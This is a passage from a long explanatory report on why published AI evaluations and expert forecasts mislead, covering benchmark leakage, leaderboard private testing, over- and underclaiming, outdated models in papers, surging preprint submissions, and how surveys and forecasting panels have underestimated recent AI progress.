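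We can't use the 329 studies to estimate how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors and did not sample all research. The studies also mostly come from scientists who use machine learning as a tool, not from the companies that build the largest models. Those companies have a related problem, because they train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of tests later used to score the models.

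### Leaderboards and private retries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, was meant to be harder to game than a fixed test. Visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

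*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before launching its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The study observed no private tests by academic laboratories. A company that picks the highest of 27 scores benefits from luck in the same way as the best of the ten pneumonia teams.

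The team entered two identical copies of one model, without telling the site, to see how much luck matters. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The team then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from noise. Arena had a better answer to the paper's most dramatic claim, that testing ten versions can add about 100 points. Singh and colleagues got that number from a simulation, and elsewhere in the paper they put the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical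 note, Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the team had assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to less than 52%.

The two sides were partly describing different things. An advantage due to luck disappears as new votes come in, but a company that tests 27 versions can also find the one Arena's visitors actually prefer. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. But visitors may prefer a longer or friendlier answer to a more accurate one. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests, rose from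 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to the live site. The experiment still illustrates how a model can improve at a test without becoming much more useful.

Both sides had a stake, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its reputation. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response had missed the more interesting point, that the unpublished scores would have shown how well companies were doing at building useful models. Without those scores, an outsider who sees one good Llama score can't tell whether the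 other 26 versions were nearly as good or much worse.

### Overstated conclusions

Even when a score is accurate, a paper may claim too much for it. In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Andaur Navarro and colleagues looked for what medical researchers call spin, wording that makes a result seem better than it is. According to the appendicitis review, they found overly strong or leading language in more than half of the cancer studies they examined, and reporting inconsistent with the results in about a quarter. The second figure is more worrying, because a researcher can call a good result "excellent" without misleading anyone. They also found that abstracts disagreed with the main text much more often than an earlier review had found in other cancer research, which matters because a busy doctor may read only the abstract.

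Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that researchers are a major source of AI hype and share the blame with journalists and advertisers. Developers often test a system on tidy data and say little about how uncertain its predictions are. They may also describe a high score on a multiple-choice test as "language understanding", which is a much larger claim. Funders who expect quick returns create what Thais, borrowing from the social scientist Steve Rayner, calls a "novelty trap", in which researchers gain by exaggerating how fast and original their work is and by saying less about safety and reliability. The same pressure may encourage promotional language in grant applications.

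In Thais's account, these incentives reinforce one another. A large model's record score attracts money for larger models, which then set the next record. Other approaches get less money and produce fewer results, so they look less promising than they might be. Researchers then come to believe the well-funded approach is the only serious one.

Thais gives examples of the harm this can do. Outsiders who checked a widely used sepsis-detection program from the health software company Epic found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms. But she chose her examples to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often systems fail in this way.

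Thais also makes the opposite mistake. She argues that recent language models often do well on tests by exploiting superficial clues, but her main evidence is a 2019 study of BERT, a 2018 Google model far weaker than the systems people were arguing about in 2024. She also suggests that the limitations of current language models might leave them "of limited practical utility", which already looks much too pessimistic.

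### New papers about old models

Thais's reliance on an old model is typical of the literature. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old the language models in 1,845 comparative studies were when the studies appeared online. The median age was 474 days, or almost 16 months. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure was low partly because hardly any chatbots were old enough to be out of date. More than two thirds of the 2026 studies tested models at least a year old, and a tenth tested models at least three and a half years old.

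Medical research has a similar delay. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model family each study named and the study's publication. By the second quarter of 2026, the average gap across the field was about a year and a half, and it was still growing even though researchers had been switching to newer models. If they had kept to the mix of model families they studied in 2023, the average would have been more than two and a half years.

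Such a study could easily mislead the health ministry. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* appeared in January 2025 but tested models as they stood in late 2023, a delay the paper acknowledges. It also left out every question with an image, so its results show what older chatbots knew about radiology but almost nothing about whether newer ones could read a scan.

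Peer review causes part of the delay, but researchers also start with old models. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, a 2024 review of 142 studies, found that GPT-3.5 made up just over half of the models tested. GPT-4, its much stronger successor, made up only 30%, although OpenAI had released it in March 2023. Researchers probably chose GPT-3.5 partly because it was free to use.

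An old result can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old. That is shorter than the other estimates, but the sample was small and not random. The audit argues that delay becomes a scientific problem when researchers draw conclusions about present AI from a much older system. If a hospital bought a program in 2024 and still uses it, a 2024 study of that program may be the best evidence available, though it would be a poor guide to what the hospital could buy today.

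### Weak tests and unreleased systems

Researchers can also underestimate a new model by testing it badly. A model's score depends on its harness, the software that provides its instructions and tools and sets how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model solves 40% of programming tasks at the first attempt. If the harness lets it test its code and try up to three times, it will solve about 78%, provided that each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success. An academic who reports 40% and a company that reports 78% may both be right about the same model.

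*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* warns that even a 20-day-old result can mislead if the researchers don't describe the harness, the software that runs the model during the test. A harness that lets a model check its answers against the truth and try again can raise its score, but the higher score isn't always more useful. A program that reads X-rays can't check its answers that way, so the ministry should look at its score on the first attempt.

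Companies may hold back their strongest systems, so papers about public models show only the minimum that AI can do. But companies also keep quiet about their failures. An outsider who sees only successful releases may therefore underestimate the best current system and overestimate how likely the next one is to be better.

### The case against underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, thought that his colleagues' efforts to resist hype had gone too far. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are. He accepts that hype is real and harmful, but complains that researchers hold positive claims to a higher standard than negative ones.

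One of his examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test. The additions fooled the best programs of the time but not people. Researchers kept citing the result as a weakness of "current" systems even after newer models had made large gains. On one version of the test, the best 2017 program scored 39 out of 100 and a 2019 model scored 69. The newer model still had the weakness but made about half as many errors.

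Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the limitations of language models. None of them covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the conference was nearly three years. The sample was small, and the delay at a second conference later that year was about two years. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. DeBERTa worked in much the same way as BERT, so the researchers could probably have tested it with little extra effort.

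This delay makes the literature lopsided. Bowman points out that researchers deliberately repeat each success with the next generation of models, but seldom check whether an old failure has disappeared. A student who reads everything on a subject will therefore find the newest models' successes alongside the failures of much older ones. She may conclude that the successes are fragile, even though the failures come from models that nobody would choose any more.

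Other underclaims come from tests that researchers design to be hard. To build an adversarial test set, people try out questions on a model and keep those it gets wrong. That model then scores 0%, however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman notes that one could also build a test on which a careful human scores 0%, because people disagree about some answers and the majority view would count as correct. Such a test can show how a model fails, but its score doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

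Researchers also turn philosophical arguments into predictions. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language. Bowman finds this convincing under some definitions of "meaning". Some papers that cite the argument imply that such a system will translate or answer questions badly, but that doesn't follow.

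Underclaiming can backfire on the people who do it. Suppose critics say that a company's biased program for screening job applicants understands nothing. The company can see that the program saves time, so it ignores their accurate warning that the program discriminates. Bowman also worried that a field which kept denying its progress would be unprepared for much more capable AI. He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say which model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

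*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) defends underclaiming as reasonable caution that counterbalances exaggeration, but accepts that a focus on adversarial failures can overshadow acceptable results in more typical cases. The defence would work if everyone heard both sides and the two errors were about the same size. But investors may hear mostly from enthusiasts and students mostly from critics, so each group ends up with a different mistake. Even someone who hears both sides may not know which claims to discount.

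A stronger defence of studying failures is that even rare ones can matter a great deal. A program that reads 98% of scans correctly may still be unsafe if it misses the same kind of tumour every time, and an average score would not show this. Studying an older model can also be sensible if people still use it. Both points are compatible with Bowman's proposal, since a researcher can report a dangerous failure and still say which model it came from.

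Bowman shows that reviewers accept underclaiming and that it often looks like modesty, but not that researchers build careers on it. A surprising failure in a famous model is publishable for the same reason as a surprising success, so journals probably encourage researchers to exaggerate both. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of exaggeration is more common.

### More papers than anyone can read

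AI has recently made it much easier to write papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

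According to Gault (2026), arXiv's moderators had noticed more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors dividing one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small group of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time. The submission limit may not slow them much. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns.

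Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in the first month of the limit. There might have been even more papers without the limit, so this doesn't prove that it failed.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based the limit on how much time its volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. She argues that researchers who use AI can get from one question to the next in days, and that their work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If she is right, some of the extra papers are worth reading, and the limit will delay them too.

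The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions to each of its two previous meetings. For 2027 the organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable guess, and the public list of submissions shows 1,665. The main machine-learning conferences are far larger. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* puts submissions to one of them, ICLR, at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

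Nobody may be an author on more than five STOC papers. The call for papers also requires authors to identify themselves and post each paper publicly on arXiv before the 2 November deadline, which may account for some of arXiv's record submissions in October. Authors must send in a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author appears and explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. The organisers describe all this as an experiment.

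These figures are good evidence that publication pressure has grown, or at least that authors can now respond to it with less effort. Authors would have little reason to split one study into several papers if they weren't rewarded for publishing more. But the figures don't show that papers have become less accurate. A thin paper can be correct, and a proof can be valid even if its author can't explain it. STOC's organisers worry about authors who solve important problems with AI and can't answer questions about the solution. That worry makes sense only if AI is already very good at mathematics, so the rules are indirect evidence of a capability that many published tests of older models would miss.

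The flood of papers could still distort what experts believe by making them more selective about what they read. Spending ten minutes on each of the 60,000 ICLR submissions would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have to rely more on headlines, social media and recommendations from friends, all of which favour surprising results. The best-of-ten problem would also get slightly worse. If 40 equally good pneumonia programs competed instead of ten, the winner's average score would rise from about 81.5% to 82.2%.

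### What the pathologist would get wrong

Suppose the pathologist reads in January 2027 that the best available program detects pneumonia with 92% accuracy. The program's true accuracy is probably lower. Selection alone might have inflated the score by a point or two if the test was large, and leakage could have inflated it by much more. But she would probably be wrong to conclude that no program can do better than 92%, because teams may have beaten that score while the paper was in review.

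She is also likely to expect too much of the program in an ordinary hospital, where the scanners and patients differ from those in the test. The gap can be large, as it was for Epic's sepsis program. With general-purpose chatbots, she could easily expect too little. Most of the papers she finds will describe models at least a year old, often without the tools that a hospital would give them, and some will use questions that researchers chose because a model had answered them wrongly. If she reads that chatbots misread laboratory reports, she needs to know which chatbots were tested before she warns anyone about the current ones.

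She will almost certainly underestimate the most capable systems, since papers lag behind them and leave out unreleased ones. If the health ministry asks her whether to buy the program in the paper, she should assume it will do worse than 92% until the ministry has tried it on its own patients' scans. If the ministry asks what AI will be able to do when today's medical students qualify, she should start from something better than the program she read about.

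## Have expert forecasts of AI been too high or too low?

Experts who rely on published papers are likely to expect too little of the newest AI systems. Since about 2022, experts in most surveys and panels have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, programming and exam-style tests. Predictions that AI would soon drive everyone's cars or replace radiologists were too high, but many of these came from a few famous people, so they may not reflect what experts in general expected.

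### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts on AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions, usually outside AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the process encouraged participants to make accurate forecasts and explain them persuasively. Participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

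The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 with known answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
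| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gives something a 25% chance isn't necessarily wrong when it happens, because one in four such things should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse. The four results weren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise every score at once. If they had been, the experts' figures would imply about a 0.2% chance of all four happening. Even without independence, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

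The same people expected too much of green technology. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

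The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We would see the same pattern if experts were simply more hopeful about technology, whether or not it was about to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the extrapolation. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use these results to decide whose view of AI's dangers to trust.

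### What thousands of AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It received responses from 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. About 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023. Some of the funding came from Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety work, but the team paid participants and limited what the invitation revealed about the subject, so that the survey wouldn't attract only people with strong views. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This low share suggests that the survey didn't mainly attract people with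 strong views, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who hadn't thought extensively about the question.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement calls, so the date depends partly on the analysts' choices.

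In 2022, the researchers gave an even chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date had moved by only one year since 2016, but in 2023 it moved to 2047, 13 years sooner.

The team also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecast in 2023 was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for every task.

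These two dates are very hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. For both questions, respondents were told to consider only what was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Yet the date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare.

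They don't know why, but differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may also have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

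Another difference in wording doubled the forecast wait for machines that could do every task. The implied wait was 17 years for the half of respondents who gave the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years for the half who gave the probability for particular years. An effect of hype would be hard to detect among effects this large. The health ministry could also easily mistake a difference in wording for a change in experts' views if it asked one year when AI would be able to do all of a radiologist's tasks, and the next year when AI would be able to replace radiologists.

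The 13-year fall came after a year in which companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the press covered AI heavily. The researchers may have been responding to better systems, to the publicity or to both. Their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were forecast to happen earlier than before and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. A change of mood could explain why answers to the vaguest question changed most, but forecasts of distant events can also shift by more years.

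### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Some expert forecasts have been about right. Levermore (2023) checked 32 forecasts of specific tasks from the 2016 survey. By his estimate, the experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and ten were. He also found that the forecasts would have been less accurate if the predicted waits had all been one and a half times as long, or shorter by the same factor. Some of his judgments about tasks were subjective, and he could count only achievements that companies had made public.

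The forecasts were good on average, but AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and computer code, and more slowly in robotics and at playing games. In 2016 the median researcher gave machines an even chance of folding laundry as well as people within about five and a half years, but Levermore judged that they still couldn't in 2023.

Many researchers had also become more cautious about specific tasks. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare across the surveys, 15 had later forecast dates in the newer survey than in 2016. Shortly afterwards, AI began to beat forecasts by a wide margin.

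### Mathematics arrives decades early

The researchers' largest known error was about mathematics. The 2023 survey asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem like the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The researchers expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050.

The date in the next survey was no earlier, although AI Impacts summarized its overall results as "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate in December 2024 was about 2054. The two surveys' figures may differ by a few years because the analysts combined the answers differently, but both dates were decades too late.

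On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. The AI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. According to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), around 10,000 AI agents solved the problem, about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours checking the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step.

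AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. OpenAI needed about four days. The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years, but they waited 21 months.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have called an AI solving a Millennium problem a sign that it was time to panic. He admits that he once doubted such things would happen, though some people now say that nobody ever did. The surveys support his memory, since researchers forecast such advances for the 2050s.

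### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects new forecasts every month. The panel includes more than 300 experts, among them 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The organisers also put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

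People in the four professions gave similar answers. The organisers made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found statistically significant differences in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not clearly more sceptical than the others, and people in the industry were not clearly more optimistic.

This may be consistent with the wide gap that Sacher and colleagues found between Anthropic's staff and the public. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia. If those 20 were much more optimistic than everyone else, the other 56 members' forecasts could have hidden the difference. LEAP was also comparing these members with other experts rather than with the public. It did find a gap between experts and the public, with the public expecting less progress in 71%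 of the comparisons.

A mistake in the first LEAP report shows how easily forecasts can be misunderstood. The organisers had described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. The report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the question had asked what *share of the panel* would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the best description of events. A forecaster who was almost certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. The organisers corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake on an online forum.

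LEAP's forecasts about mathematics were less pessimistic than those of AI Impacts' respondents. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. The event happened, which doesn't by itself make 60% a bad forecast, but most people who expected a solution in 2026 would have given a higher chance of one by 2040.

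LEAP's short-term forecasts of AI's programming ability have been too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader who commented on the report pointed out that the hardest part had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while each of the best earlier models had solved one. With so few problems, a little luck makes a large difference to the score.

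A second miss is harder to attribute to luck. METR, an organisation that tests AI, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

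In the June update, LEAP also asked its experts about AGI, which it defines as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts on the whole thought AGI would probably arrive after 2050 or never, and a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading.

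This date is slightly later than the 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. The surveys polled different groups, so the later date doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, such distant dates are strange after two and a half years in which AI kept beating short-term forecasts. The LEAP experts raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect.

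### Who came closest?

Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his reckoning, anyone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done quite well.

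In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so his conclusion vindicates him. But he also reports his own errors. As a member of LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium rank by the end of 2027.

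His choice of questions matters more than his motives. Much of his evidence concerns AI companies' revenue and AI's abilities in mathematics and programming, which have all grown exceptionally fast. A ranking based on questions about robots might look quite different. Eighteen months is also a short period, and if AI advanced unusually fast during it, the most optimistic group would rank first even if its general judgement was poor.

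Some other optimistic forecasters also did well. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI taking over much of AI research within a few years. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so the scenario was too fast but still among the most accurate forecasts. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that its participants expected AI in 2025 to close most of the gap with the best human performance on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. By May, a model had passed the median human expert. People who seek out AI forecasting surveys may follow the field more closely than most researchers, or they may just be optimists who happened to be right.

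Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions and judged that only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures were company leaders' predictions about 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human.

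Todd and the website can both be right. The website counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd asks how late it was. The website also selects attention-getting predictions, which are probably bolder than most. But not every late prediction should be excused, because a forecast that is pushed back a year every year will always seem only slightly late. In December 2024, for example, Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Early in 2026 he was saying that it might happen by the end of 2026.

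### Cars, radiologists and the economy

Driverless cars are the best-known case of experts and companies expecting too much of AI. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. LEAP's organisers put driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips at 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed made less extreme forecasts, but between 2016 and 2023 they pushed back the date by which they expected truck driving to be automated. LEAP's median expert now expects driverless cars to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, which would require their share to grow more than seventyfold in six years.

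Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the AAAI report's chapter on hype, was more cautious. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and space travel, often giving a year before which he thought something would not happen. He has graded them every January since, and events have mostly supported his caution about cars. He deserves credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong, but his success with cars is little evidence of how well he can predict progress in language models, which doesn't depend on handling rain, roadworks or pedestrians.

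In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Hospitals still need radiologists, and a country that had taken Hinton's advice would now be missing ten years of new trainees.

Hinton combined a forecast about capability with advice about staffing. Programs became good at finding particular diseases on scans, so he was partly right about capability. But a radiologist also has to notice things nobody asked about, compare a scan with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors. Even a program that could do all this would need approval from regulators and a hospital willing to trust it. Hinton had been right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, but that did not make him a good judge of how hospitals work.

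Predictions about the wider economy are harder to score. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030. Todd says that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. Most forecasters had expected this, so the leaders' boldest claims on these questions did not represent expert opinion.

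### Too low on capability, too high on deployment?

Experts may underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon people will use it. A laboratory can show that AI can solve a famous problem by succeeding once, and it can discard every failed attempt. But a driverless taxi has to work on almost every trip, and its owner also needs permits, insurance and willing passengers. An expert who sees an impressive demonstration may not allow for these further requirements.

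Some of the evidence fits this pattern. The panels' worst underestimates were about mathematics and programming, while the predictions about taxis and radiologists were much too high. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how quickly companies would build machines to capture carbon dioxide.

But there are exceptions on both sides. Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human and the 2016 forecasts about folding laundry were about capability, and both were too high. Driverless cars are only partly a deployment failure, since for years they couldn't drive safely enough without a person ready to take over.

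Some deployment forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have an annual revenue rate of only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

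The comparison is also unfair because the two kinds of forecast often come from different people. Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI's abilities come from surveys and panels of hundreds of ordinary experts, while those that overestimated its use come mostly from famous people whose mistakes others remember. To separate the effect of the question from that of the forecaster, we need the same people to answer both kinds of question. LEAP does this, and on the questions with answers so far, its forecasts of AI's use have also been too low, though by less than its forecasts of AI's abilities.

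Experts have recently underestimated how well AI would do computer-based tasks whose answers are easy to check, and how quickly people would pay for such systems. They and company leaders have overestimated AI when it had to act in the physical world or take over a whole job. Reading scans falls between the two. The images are digital, but confirming a diagnosis can take months, and the hospital needs someone to take responsibility. The ministry therefore shouldn't assume that AI in radiology will advance as fast as AI in mathematics, or as slowly as driverless cars.

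### Did hype make experts too cautious?

Expert surveys and panels have underestimated recent AI capabilities, whereas the predictions that AI's founders made in the 1960s were too high. The recent underestimates are evidence that hype has not inflated experts' forecasts across the board. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. If so, the researchers who didn't reply expected even less, and the true error is larger than the surveys suggest.

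Hype could still have affected the forecasts. Suppose two researchers in a 2024 survey both said that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2054. The first researcher's own evidence pointed to 2070, but the excitement around her persuaded her to choose an earlier date. Hype made her more optimistic and also more accurate. The second privately thought 2040 but added 14 years because he believed companies always exaggerate. He overcorrected for hype, which made his forecast less accurate.

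There are some signs that experts have overcorrected for hype. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics that followed, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, though it was reasonable to be suspicious of him because he has invested in AI. The AAAI report says that researchers learned to avoid speculation after earlier promises failed. This habit would make forecasts too cautious when progress speeds up.

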